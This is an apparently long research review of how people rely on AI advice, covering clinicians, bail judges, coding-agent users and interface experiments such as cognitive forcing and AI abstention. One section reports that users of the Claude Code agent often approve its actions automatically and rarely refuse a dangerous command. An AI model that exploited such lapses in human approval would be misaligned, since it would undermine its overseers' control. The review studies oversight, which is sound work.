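Küper and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues in which clinicians at all levels benefited from AI, the least experienced most. Regression to the mean cannot explain such a result if researchers grouped the doctors by years of experience or job title, because luck in the test does not affect either. It is a serious concern only where researchers identified the weaker doctors from their scores in the same test.

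Novices may also gain more from advice because they start out less accurate. Suppose a trainee is right 60% of the time, a consultant 80% and the AI 90%. If advice moves each halfway to the AI's accuracy, the trainee gains 15 percentage points and the consultant gains 5. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the trainee gains 5 points and the consultant loses 5. A finding that novices gain most may therefore depend on how accurate the AI is, even when novices and experts use its advice in the same way.

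The eardrum experiment did not follow this pattern. The suggestions were right 86% of the time, so doctors with up to five years of experience, who started at 61%, had more room to improve than those with at least 11 years, who started at 69%. Yet the less experienced doctors gained 12 points and the more experienced doctors gained 11. Among the radiographers, qualified staff started out more accurate than students and also gained more, 7.5 points compared with 4.4.

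Small samples are another reason for caution. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies that compared doctors' readings of scans with and without AI. In the 23 studies that could be combined, AI raised the share of cancers detected from 67% to 79%, and the share of cancer-free cases correctly identified from 82% to 87%. But the median study had only 5.5 readers, and there were concerns about bias in half of the studies.

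A study with six readers might compare three junior doctors with three senior ones. Even if it measured each reader's benefit perfectly, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation between readers. With 70 readers in each group, it would be about 0.17 times. Showing each reader hundreds of scans would not reduce this error, because the three junior doctors may still be unlike other junior doctors.

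Yu and colleagues suggest that their larger and more varied sample may explain why they did not confirm the links between experience and benefit reported in earlier studies. Their study covers only one AI system and one kind of image, and the AI gave probabilities without marking where on the X-ray it had found something. Novices could benefit more from a different system, but a hospital should not assume so without testing it.

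### Whether doctors learn from contrary evidence

Experience would protect doctors more if they noticed from their patients' results that a system was wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians who averaged 13 years of work experience. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

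The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89% of patients with the high-sensitivity label and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the other group, when the correct answer for both was 50. Their general opinion of AI did not significantly predict how they allocated the drug.

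The physicians' own decisions made the labels look accurate. The expected recovery rates were

high-sensitivity label: 0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20% = about 65%

low-sensitivity label: 0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20% = 48%

A physician who compared the two groups' recovery rates would have seen a difference of about 17 points, entirely because one group received the drug more often. To discover the error, physicians had to compare only patients who had received the drug. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and physicians again trusted the labels and did not realise this.

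Feedback did make the students tested by Jones and colleagues warier of an unreliable assistant, but they learned directly whether each answer was right, whereas doctors usually see only what happened to the patient. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users without medical training. However, because the disease was invented, the physicians could not use their medical knowledge. They might have questioned labels that contradicted what they knew about a real drug.

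Training in AI did not fully protect doctors either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without deliberate errors. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Whether novices and experts need different displays

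Küper and colleagues recommend designing systems that help less experienced users who tend to trust technology to spot AI errors, and that encourage experienced doctors to engage with the AI's recommendations and reconsider their first decisions. This advice follows from the direction of the effects they found, but they tested only one display. Dermatologists with up to five years of experience improved by 0.7 percentage points with AI, and those with more experience by 1.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced group also reached only 64% with AI, well below the AI's own 79%, so prompts to reconsider might help both groups.

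The radiographers' results hint that the same display might suit students and qualified radiographers differently. After seeing the heatmap, students' accuracy fell from 49.9% to 45.6%, while qualified radiographers' accuracy hardly changed (57.4% and 57.5%). Both groups were most accurate after also seeing the AI's diagnosis, at 54.3% for students and 64.9% for qualified radiographers. A hospital might therefore consider hiding the heatmap from students, although Rainey and colleagues could not determine how either group would have done with the diagnosis alone, because everyone saw the heatmap first.

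The radiologists' results give a better idea of how much tailoring could achieve, at least when the only choice is whether to provide AI. The average error across all radiologists would fall by 0.06 points if everyone used the AI, and by 0.24 points if only the half who benefited most used it. Perfect selection would therefore quadruple the benefit, but the improvement would still be small compared with errors of 6 to 14 points. The gain could be larger on tasks where benefits vary more, such as deciding whether an X-ray is abnormal.

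Seniority and skill don't reliably identify who benefits, so Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with and without the AI, under realistic conditions and on cases similar to those they will see. A hospital that did this would need enough cases to distinguish radiologists who perform worse because of the AI from those who did worse by chance. It might also have to repeat the test after a software update, because the benefit depends on which mistakes the AI makes.

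## Records of AI systems in everyday use

Few organisations test each user with and without an AI system, but many keep logs of when staff accept, change or stop what a system proposes. These decisions have real consequences, unlike most decisions in experiments. But users don't all see the same cases, and the right answer is often unknown. Two people who trust the system equally may therefore accept its advice at different rates because their work differs.

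### New and experienced users of a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to do programming tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised the company's agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action. Users could turn on automatic approval instead, and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

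Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. People who approve each action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens, while those who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong.

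A rough calculation gives the conditions under which this change of method would explain the whole increase in interruptions. Let *m* be the percentage of turns that users interrupt when they approve actions manually, and *a* the percentage when they approve them automatically. If neither depends on experience, then

new users: 0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5

experienced users: 0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21. If the true gap between the two modes is smaller than 20 points, experienced users must also interrupt more often within at least one mode.

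Users may interrupt an agent more often without monitoring it more closely. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to continue alone. Turns may also get longer with experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If long-standing users' turns lengthened in the same proportion, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. The comparison is only suggestive, because "expert" means someone who appears to know the task well, whether or not they have used the tool for long.

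People who approve every action manually may not check each one carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% is not itself evidence of over-reliance, since most commands are probably safe. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

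Users who give up manual approval may therefore lose little protection. But the testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to make an automated check the default in place of manual approval. The test did not measure whether people who let the agent run and interrupt it would catch more dangerous commands.

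Carefulness may also depend on what a person is checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A company that used code review to identify its careful developers could misjudge how they handle an agent's requests to run commands or read files.

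### Who stays and what they work on

Experienced users are the people who kept using the tool, and they may have differed from those who stopped even at the start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve actions automatically and 80 never do. If 16 of the 20 and 24 of the 80 keep using the tool, the rate of automatic approval among the remaining users is 40%, double the original rate, even though nobody changed their habits. This is a selection effect, a difference that arises from who or what enters a record.

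The most experienced users in Anthropic's analysis were unusual. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in the data on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session would separate changes in their habits from differences between those who stayed and those who left.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code more often on complex tasks. In separate data from software other companies built on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Users who move to harder work could therefore use automatic approval more and also interrupt more often, even if their approach to any given task stayed the same.

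Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure. The later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions and rates users' expertise on five levels. In the raw figures, experts' messages set off 2.4 times as many actions as novices' messages. After the researchers accounted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model, each step up in expertise added about 9%. Over the four steps from novice to expert, experts' messages therefore set off only about 1.4 times as many actions.

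In a comparison of similar work, 15% of novices' sessions showed verifiable signs of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise. This comparison could still exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and users may look more knowledgeable when a session goes well.

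### Judges who override a risk algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city. Chance decided which judge handled each case, which makes the judges easier to compare. For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again before trial. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of these two outcomes, which the researchers call misconduct.

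Judges who release few people will tend to see little misconduct, however poor their judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 70% who had the lowest risk scores:

effect of overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

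A positive result means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

The second rate is hard to measure because judges detained some people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody can observe whether those people would have missed court. The researchers could estimate the rate because the city assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so judges saw similar mixes of people.

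Suppose a strict judge releases 80% of the defendants whom the algorithm would release, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A more lenient judge releases 90% of a similar group, and 13% commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the algorithm. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm but a misconduct rate of 16% has therefore raised misconduct by 2 percentage points by overriding it. This estimate would be wrong if the lenient judge had received safer defendants.

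Random assignment let the study establish much more than it otherwise could have. Without using it, the researchers would have had to allow for the possibility that every detained person, or none of them, would have committed misconduct if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

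The more accurate judges would have been hard to identify in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the less accurate judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in which advice they rejected. The two groups were also similar in age and other demographic characteristics, politics and years of experience. The only notable difference in background was that the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

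The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information available to the original one. The better judges' actual decisions outperformed the predicted ones, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The other judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones.

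In a survey about setting money bail, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

Random assignment made the judges' cases comparable, but the link with law enforcement could still reflect some other difference between the judges. The estimates also assume that the line was extended correctly and that judges aimed only to reduce misconduct. The main findings held with other ways of extending the line, for different kinds of misconduct and across groups of defendants, but they come from one city and one fairly simple algorithm.

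Even in this setting, people may agree with an algorithm without trusting it. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released person commits a crime. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

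A judge's reliance can also change with circumstances. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct rates changed little. A log that covered only the weeks before an election would have misrepresented how these judges usually behave.

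### Differences between staff in hospitals and companies

Use of the same tool can vary enormously within one employer. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* (2025) asked clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, how often they used AI-generated drafts of their notes. After 42 days with the software, 264 clinicians gave these estimates:

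| Visits in which the clinician used an AI draft | Share of clinicians |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Up to 24% | 35.2% |
| 25–49% | 14.8% |
| 50–74% | 17.1% |
| 75% or more | 31.4% |

About two-thirds of the clinicians were near one end of the scale or the other. They gave their own estimates, which may be less accurate than a log. The answers don't show whether the drafts were right or how much of them the clinicians kept after editing. The software may summarise consultations badly in some specialties, in which case a doctor who rarely uses the drafts could be relying on it appropriately.

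Companies that make coding tools, such as Cursor, can directly observe whether users accept an AI's code. Cursor describes a study of tens of thousands of its users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. According to Plushcap's summary of the study, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, users accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of experience. If the typical acceptance rate were 50%, it would rise to 53%.

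Differences in the work could explain that gap. LeadDev reports that experienced users more often asked the agent to plan or explain. Developers who plan first may give clearer instructions and get better code, which they would have good reason to accept more often. By contrast, MIT Sloan describes a study of three companies in which less experienced developers were more likely to adopt an AI coding assistant. Both results could be true, since adopting a tool is different from accepting a particular piece of code.

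Records of AI use that include work results can show whether the AI helped. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so workers who had it could be compared with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

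Gilbert + Tobin's *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*, a law firm's summary, reports that workers followed 38% of the AI's suggestions on average. Those who followed the most had the largest gains in efficiency, but even the fifth who followed the fewest gained 10%. The employer did not assign anyone to follow more suggestions, so those who followed the most may have received suggestions that suited their customers better.

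### Real use compared with experiments

People appear to differ more in real use than in experiments. In the hospital survey, clinicians' use of drafts had a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points, estimated from the midpoint of each response range. In the alien puzzles, lasting differences in over-reliance had a standard deviation of about 23 points. This comparison is rough because the survey measured use of drafts, while the puzzles measured acceptance of flawed recommendations.

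People can also differ in more ways in everyday use, because they can often change a tool's settings. For example, a developer can turn on automatic approval once to cover every action in a session. Two developers whose trust differs only slightly could therefore behave very differently, one reviewing every command and the other none.

Differences between experience groups are not clearly wider in real use than in tests. The rate of automatic approval differed by about 20 percentage points between new and long-standing users of Claude Code, but the gap in acceptance rates between experience groups was much smaller among Cursor users. In a test on ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found that professors accepted 66% of recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, while senior residents accepted 84%. The more accurate bail judges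 had about as many years of experience as the less accurate ones.

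## Experiments giving the same interface to different people

Usage records cannot show whether another interface would serve some people better, so researchers have run experiments with enforced pauses, explanations, the order of decisions and warnings about an AI's values. In most cases one interface was about as good as any other for every group, or the groups were too small to tell. The clearest sign that different groups do better with different interfaces comes from research on an AI that sometimes withholds its advice.

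### Cognitive forcing and need for cognition

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 American online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement of similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On three of every 12 questions, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

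Two ordinary versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. Three others used cognitive forcing, which required people to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. A sixth version had no AI. Each participant used two versions chosen at random.

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary versions accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI picked the right one 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

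Forcing made almost no difference across all questions: people got 57% of ingredients right with it and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People who thought harder about the advice apparently rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and liking, on average, although those differences could be due to chance. Across versions, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

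Buçinca and colleagues had planned to check whether forcing helped some people more than others. They measured need for cognition with four questions and split participants at the median. The table gives percentages of answers. A "fully correct" answer has both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement.

| Outcome | High need for cognition: ordinary, forcing | Low need for cognition: ordinary, forcing |
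|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accepted its ingredient | 77, 57 | 50, 37 |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 8, 29 | 9, 26 |
| AI wrong: fully correct | 2, 11 | 3, 6 |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 66, 68 | 45, 44 |
| All questions: fully correct | 44, 43 | 25, 21 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 20 percentage points among the half of participants higher in need for cognition and by 13 among the other half. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking. But they tested each half separately, not the difference between them, which is the mistake Data Colada describes. Based on the published figures, that difference is 7 points, with a margin of error of about 21. For fully correct answers, the benefits were 9 and 3 points, a difference of 6 points with a margin of error of about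 8. Forcing may well help one group more, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

If the difference is real, a protective measure could widen the gap between users. When the AI was wrong, people low in need for cognition gave fully correct answers slightly more often than the others with the ordinary versions, but their rate was 5 points lower than the others' with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues call this an intervention-generated inequality, in which everyone may benefit somewhat but those already doing well benefit most. A company that looked only at the average fall in over-reliance would miss this widening gap.

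The company would also have misjudged who needed help if it had looked only at over-reliance. People low in need for cognition accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they were no better at finding the right ingredient. They made a different mistake of their own in 38% of cases, compared with 16% for the other group using the ordinary versions.

Over all questions, forcing made one group 2 points more accurate at picking the right ingredient and the other 1 point less accurate, which is only a tiny crossover. Even if those figures were exact, tailoring would add only half a point of accuracy by the gain formula, and the standard errors are several times larger.

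Opinions of the interface differed more clearly. People high in need for cognition liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones (3.44 compared with 3.75 out of 5), while the others liked them slightly more (3.86 compared with 3.73). A rough test of this difference between the groups gives a p-value of about .05. The group that disliked forcing more also seemed to benefit more from it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forms of forcing to people low in need for cognition, who might need them and tolerate them, but did not test this.

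### Whether to answer before seeing the advice

One of those forcing designs, answering before seeing the AI's prediction, instead increased over-reliance in the university experiment by Spillner and colleagues. The experiment also tested, as planned in advance, whether this effect depended on users' knowledge of the subject, their experience with AI, and whether they saw an explanation. About half of the 152 participants who saw the prediction at once, and about half of the 146 who answered first, saw an explanation.

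The researchers found no significant interactions for over-reliance. Answering first seems to have made people more likely to accept wrong predictions whether or not they knew the subject well. In the model of overall agreement with the AI, some interactions with knowledge appeared at first, but they disappeared when the researchers removed the terms involving AI experience, so the researchers left those interactions out.

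People who rated their knowledge as low said they trusted the AI more when they saw its prediction immediately, while those who rated it as adequate or good said they trusted it more when they answered before seeing the prediction. Only 29 participants disagreed that they knew enough for the task, so the estimate for those with little knowledge is based on few people.

If each group were given the version it trusts more, the more knowledgeable users would have to answer first, and in this experiment answering first led people to accept more wrong predictions.

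The effect of the procedure differed more between the two experiments than between the people within either one. Several differences could explain this. Participants in the meal experiment had about ten options for each choice, whereas those in the university experiment answered a yes-or-no question. Buçinca and colleagues also pooled the results for answering first, waiting and clicking, after finding no significant differences among the three, so their result doesn't precisely estimate the effect of answering first alone. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants who had already put effort into their own answer were more open to the AI's. An organisation would do better to test the procedure on its own task before considering which employees should follow it.

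### Explanations in a tutoring system

An optional explanation, unlike forcing, lets users skip the extra work, so traits such as curiosity could affect who reads it. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) studied this with software that teaches an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints. The software tracked how students used its tools and gave hints when their behaviour resembled that of earlier students who had learned little.

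In one version, students could click a button to find out why they had received a hint. Three pages explained the reasons for the hint, and three more explained how the software had calculated the student's score and chosen and ranked it. The other version gave the same hints without explanations. The researchers recruited 72 students and tested their knowledge before and after the session. They left out 25 who had done well enough to receive no hints, which left 30 students with access to explanations and 17 without.

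Students who had access to explanations trusted the hints more, found them more useful and were more willing to use them again. The researchers also measured 11 characteristics of the students, including the Big Five personality traits, two kinds of curiosity, visual memory and reading proficiency. They report that need for cognition, conscientiousness and reading proficiency affected how students used the explanations or how much they learned.

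Only the 30 students with explanations could open them, so traits that predict who opened them reveal differences in use, but there is no second interface to compare. The researchers measured learning in both versions, so they could test whether a trait changes the effect of explanations on learning. But if they split these 47 students at the median of a trait, that interaction would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 11 characteristics and two outcomes, about one link would also look significant by chance.

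Conati and colleagues chose the characteristics beforehand, but testing 11 of them helps find candidates for a larger experiment and is not enough to decide which students should have explanations.

The influence of a trait may also disappear when the interface changes. Conati and colleagues describe two studies in which Millecamp and colleagues tested a music recommender. When users had to open the explanations themselves, need for cognition changed how explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they built. When the explanations were always visible, the researchers no longer found this effect, though they found others involving openness and musical knowledge. If people low in need for cognition benefit less because they don't open the explanations, showing them to everyone may help without a questionnaire to measure the trait.

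### Feedback on self-confidence

People who are too sure of their own answers may reject good advice, so another option is to correct their confidence before they use the AI. Cau and Spano (*Beyond Awareness*, 2025) tested this with predictions of people's incomes. They measured need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking (a readiness to weigh evidence against one's own view).

In their first study, 128 people each made 20 predictions without AI, then were told whether each prediction was correct and whether their confidence was too high, too low or about right. Neither trait made a detectable difference to accuracy or to how well confidence matched accuracy. Most participants (90.6%) were overconfident, and only one (0.8%) was underconfident.

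This leaves little to tailor to. A system that gave overconfident and underconfident users different help would treat nearly all of these participants alike.

In the second study, 159 people went through the same exercise and then made 20 more predictions. Some had no AI, some answered before seeing its advice, and some received help that depended on their confidence. Both groups with AI were more accurate than the group without it, but only the group that answered first also had confidence that better matched its accuracy. The researchers attribute the other AI group's lack of improvement in this match to participants copying the AI's predictions and confidence too readily. Feedback on confidence alone did not improve later decisions.

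Open-minded participants were more accurate, and a later analysis found that they rejected good advice less often. People high in need for cognition rated their own abilities more highly but were no more accurate. The sample was too small to show whether either trait changed which form of AI help was best. With about 53 people in each condition, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between a trait and the two forms of AI help only if the interaction was at least about 1.1 standard deviations.

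### Telling users about an AI's values

A warning might affect people differently if it matches some users' views and conflicts with others'. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people in India and 76 in the United States to write two short texts each, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave. OpenAI's model GPT-4o suggested the next few words as they typed.

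One group of participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to survey questions. A second group answered the same questions before seeing the chart, a third saw the AI's answers beside their own, and a fourth saw no chart. Everyone who saw the AI's values saw the same ones, so the experiment did not randomly assign people to an AI that agreed or disagreed with them.

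Reliance here was the share of the final text that came from the AI. It averaged 36% for people who saw no chart and 24% for people who saw the chart at the start. The other two versions had smaller effects that could be due to chance, and showing the AI's values beside the user's own did not reduce reliance further. The main result is less certain than it looks because the test treated each person's two texts as independent. If reliance in the two texts had a correlation of .5, the result would narrowly miss the researchers' corrected threshold for significance.

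The effect of the chart at the start was in the same direction in both countries:

| Share of text from the AI | No chart | Chart at the start | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 51% | 36% | 15 | 30% |
| United States | 22% | 11% | 11 | 48% |

Indian participants reduced their reliance more in percentage points, while Americans reduced theirs more relative to their starting level, so which group benefited more depends on the scale. The two reductions differ by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least 18, so there may be no real difference. The comparison between countries was exploratory. The same version produced the lowest reliance in both countries.

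Among people who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on the AI less, mainly when the difference concerned social values. Gao and colleagues had predicted this link but describe the analysis as exploratory. The link may have little to do with the chart, because people with different values might have found the suggestions less suitable anyway. The researchers did not fit the same model to participants who saw no chart. The model also left out participants' country, although Indian participants relied on the AI far more than Americans did.

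Whether lower reliance is an improvement depends on what the writer wants. People who saw the chart at the start wrote texts that resembled one another less, which was the researchers' aim. In the other two chart groups, texts were on average more similar than those written without a chart.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that different people may need different interfaces. In a preregistered study, the researchers predicted that withholding some AI advice would have a more positive effect on people who considered themselves experts. They recruited 600 people and analysed the 455 who passed their checks.

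Participants made eight decisions on topics such as credit cards and retirement savings, each with two good options and two or three poor ones. They answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer, but never learned whether they were right. One version of the AI always gave advice. The other told users that it would advise only when its input would help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers chose these two decisions at random.

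On the last two decisions, both versions recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The table shows how often people switched to it. The experts are the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest. The bottom row weights the two groups by size.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
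| All participants | 64.5% | 64.4% |

The average effect is almost zero, so a company that compared the two versions without separating its users would conclude that withholding advice made no difference. If the figures were exact, giving each group its better version would raise acceptance to 68.3%, nearly 4 points above either version alone.

The interaction is statistically significant (p = .016) and remains so when the researchers treat expertise as a continuous scale. Whether each group has a different best version is less certain. The fall of 5.3 points among non-experts could easily be due to chance. Calculated from the published errors, the p-value for the experts' increase is roughly .04 with the researchers' controls and .07 without them. The interaction was also significant at only the three highest of five possible cut-offs between experts and non-experts.

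People's beliefs about their own expertise mattered more than their actual skill. When the researchers repeated the analysis using the accuracy of people's first answers, they found no interaction. This would make tailoring easier, because a company could ask new users the same three questions about their skills.

Withholding advice seems to have kept the experts from losing interest. Before the AI had withheld anything, experts with a wrong first answer accepted its correction about equally often in the two versions (61% and 57%). Afterwards, they accepted it 67% of the time with the version that withheld advice and 41% of the time with the one that always gave it. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, which experts rated 2.1 out of 5 with the selective version and 2.6 with the other. But in their own model, lower effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points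 of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

Annoyance is one possible explanation. Where the selective version gave no advice, the other version advised people to switch to the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen well. Its users therefore saw about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one for users of the selective version. Among the 55 experts who always received advice, those who saw more disagreements were no less likely to accept advice later, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out each extra disagreement cutting the odds of acceptance by about 40% or raising them by about 65%.

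An exploratory analysis of final answers found that the selective version had a more positive effect on experts' accuracy than on other people's (p = .036). But the AI in this experiment was never wrong, so accepting more of its advice did no harm, and the experiment could not measure over-reliance. With a real system, experts who accepted more advice might accept more bad advice too.

Withholding good advice also directly harms decisions. On the middle four decisions, participants ended up with a good option 83% of the time with the selective version, compared with 91% when the AI always advised. On the last two, they did so 86% and 87% of the time. A system that withheld advice mainly when it was likely to be wrong would do less harm, and might even improve decisions. Before giving the selective version to confident users, a company would need to test it with an AI that makes mistakes,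 and measure the results across all decisions, including those on which the AI gives no advice.

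## Trials of assistance tailored to the user

Several research groups have built systems that choose what help to give each user and tested them in randomised trials. In the largest trials, tailored systems gave at least some users better results than a standard display of AI advice. But those systems also hid advice when the AI was wrong, and most of the improvement probably came from that, which requires information about the AI's errors but not about the user.

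When a system adapts to both the person and the case, either adaptation could explain its success. Suppose a bank's software hides uncertain recommendations from newer loan officers, and their decisions improve. The bank might have done just as well by hiding uncertain recommendations from everyone. To find out, it could test the same rule on all officers, or give some officers the version designed for the other group.

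### Using wrong advice to identify over-reliers

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) again used the alien puzzles, in which participants work out the best medicine under time pressure. In earlier experiments with these puzzles, over-reliance was fairly stable within a session, but personality questionnaires did little to predict it. The researchers therefore identified over-reliers with probe questions, puzzles in which the AI's recommendation is deliberately wrong. Someone who accepts it is probably an over-relier.

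In a first experiment, 147 people each saw one of four kinds of probe. The puzzle was easy or hard, and the advice appeared either immediately or after the participant answered. Easy puzzles worked better, as the researchers had predicted, because mainly over-reliers accept a wrong answer to an easy puzzle, while many people accept one to a hard puzzle. The best probes were easy puzzles that participants answered before seeing the advice. Two of these classified people correctly 92% of the time. Adding response times, overall reliance and personality scores did not improve accuracy.

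The tailored system in the second experiment worked in three steps:

1. For about six minutes, it gave the user a random mixture of help, including two probes.
2. It classified the user as an over-relier or not, according to their answers to the probes.
3. For the rest of the 20-minute session, it chose the form of help according to the user's group, the difficulty of the puzzle and the AI's certainty.

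The researchers based the rules for the third step on an earlier experiment. For each combination of user, difficulty and certainty, they picked the help that had produced the most accurate answers, or the fastest answers if accuracy was similar.

| Situation | Help for over-reliers | Help for other users |
|---|---|---|
| AI certain, easy puzzle | Advice immediately | Advice after answering |
| AI certain, hard puzzle | Advice immediately | Advice immediately |
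| AI uncertain | No advice | Advice immediately |

Careful users can benefit from seeing a recommendation even when the AI is unsure of it. They tend to check it, and checking a wrong medicine can help them find the right one.

The researchers labelled the AI "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, and "certain" when it recommended the best medicine or an acceptable one. The system therefore hid every wrong recommendation from over-reliers, which no real system could do reliably.

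### One set of rules for everyone

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 526 people to the tailored system or one of three alternatives: a mismatched version that gave each group the rules meant for the other, a version that always showed advice immediately, and a version that chose the help at random. Participants scored 100 for the best medicine, 50 for an acceptable one and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows how far their average score was above or below the AI's.

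| Version | Over-reliers | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Mismatched | −3 | 8 | 3 |
| Advice always shown | −3 | 9 | 4 |
| Random help | −10 | 9 | 0 |

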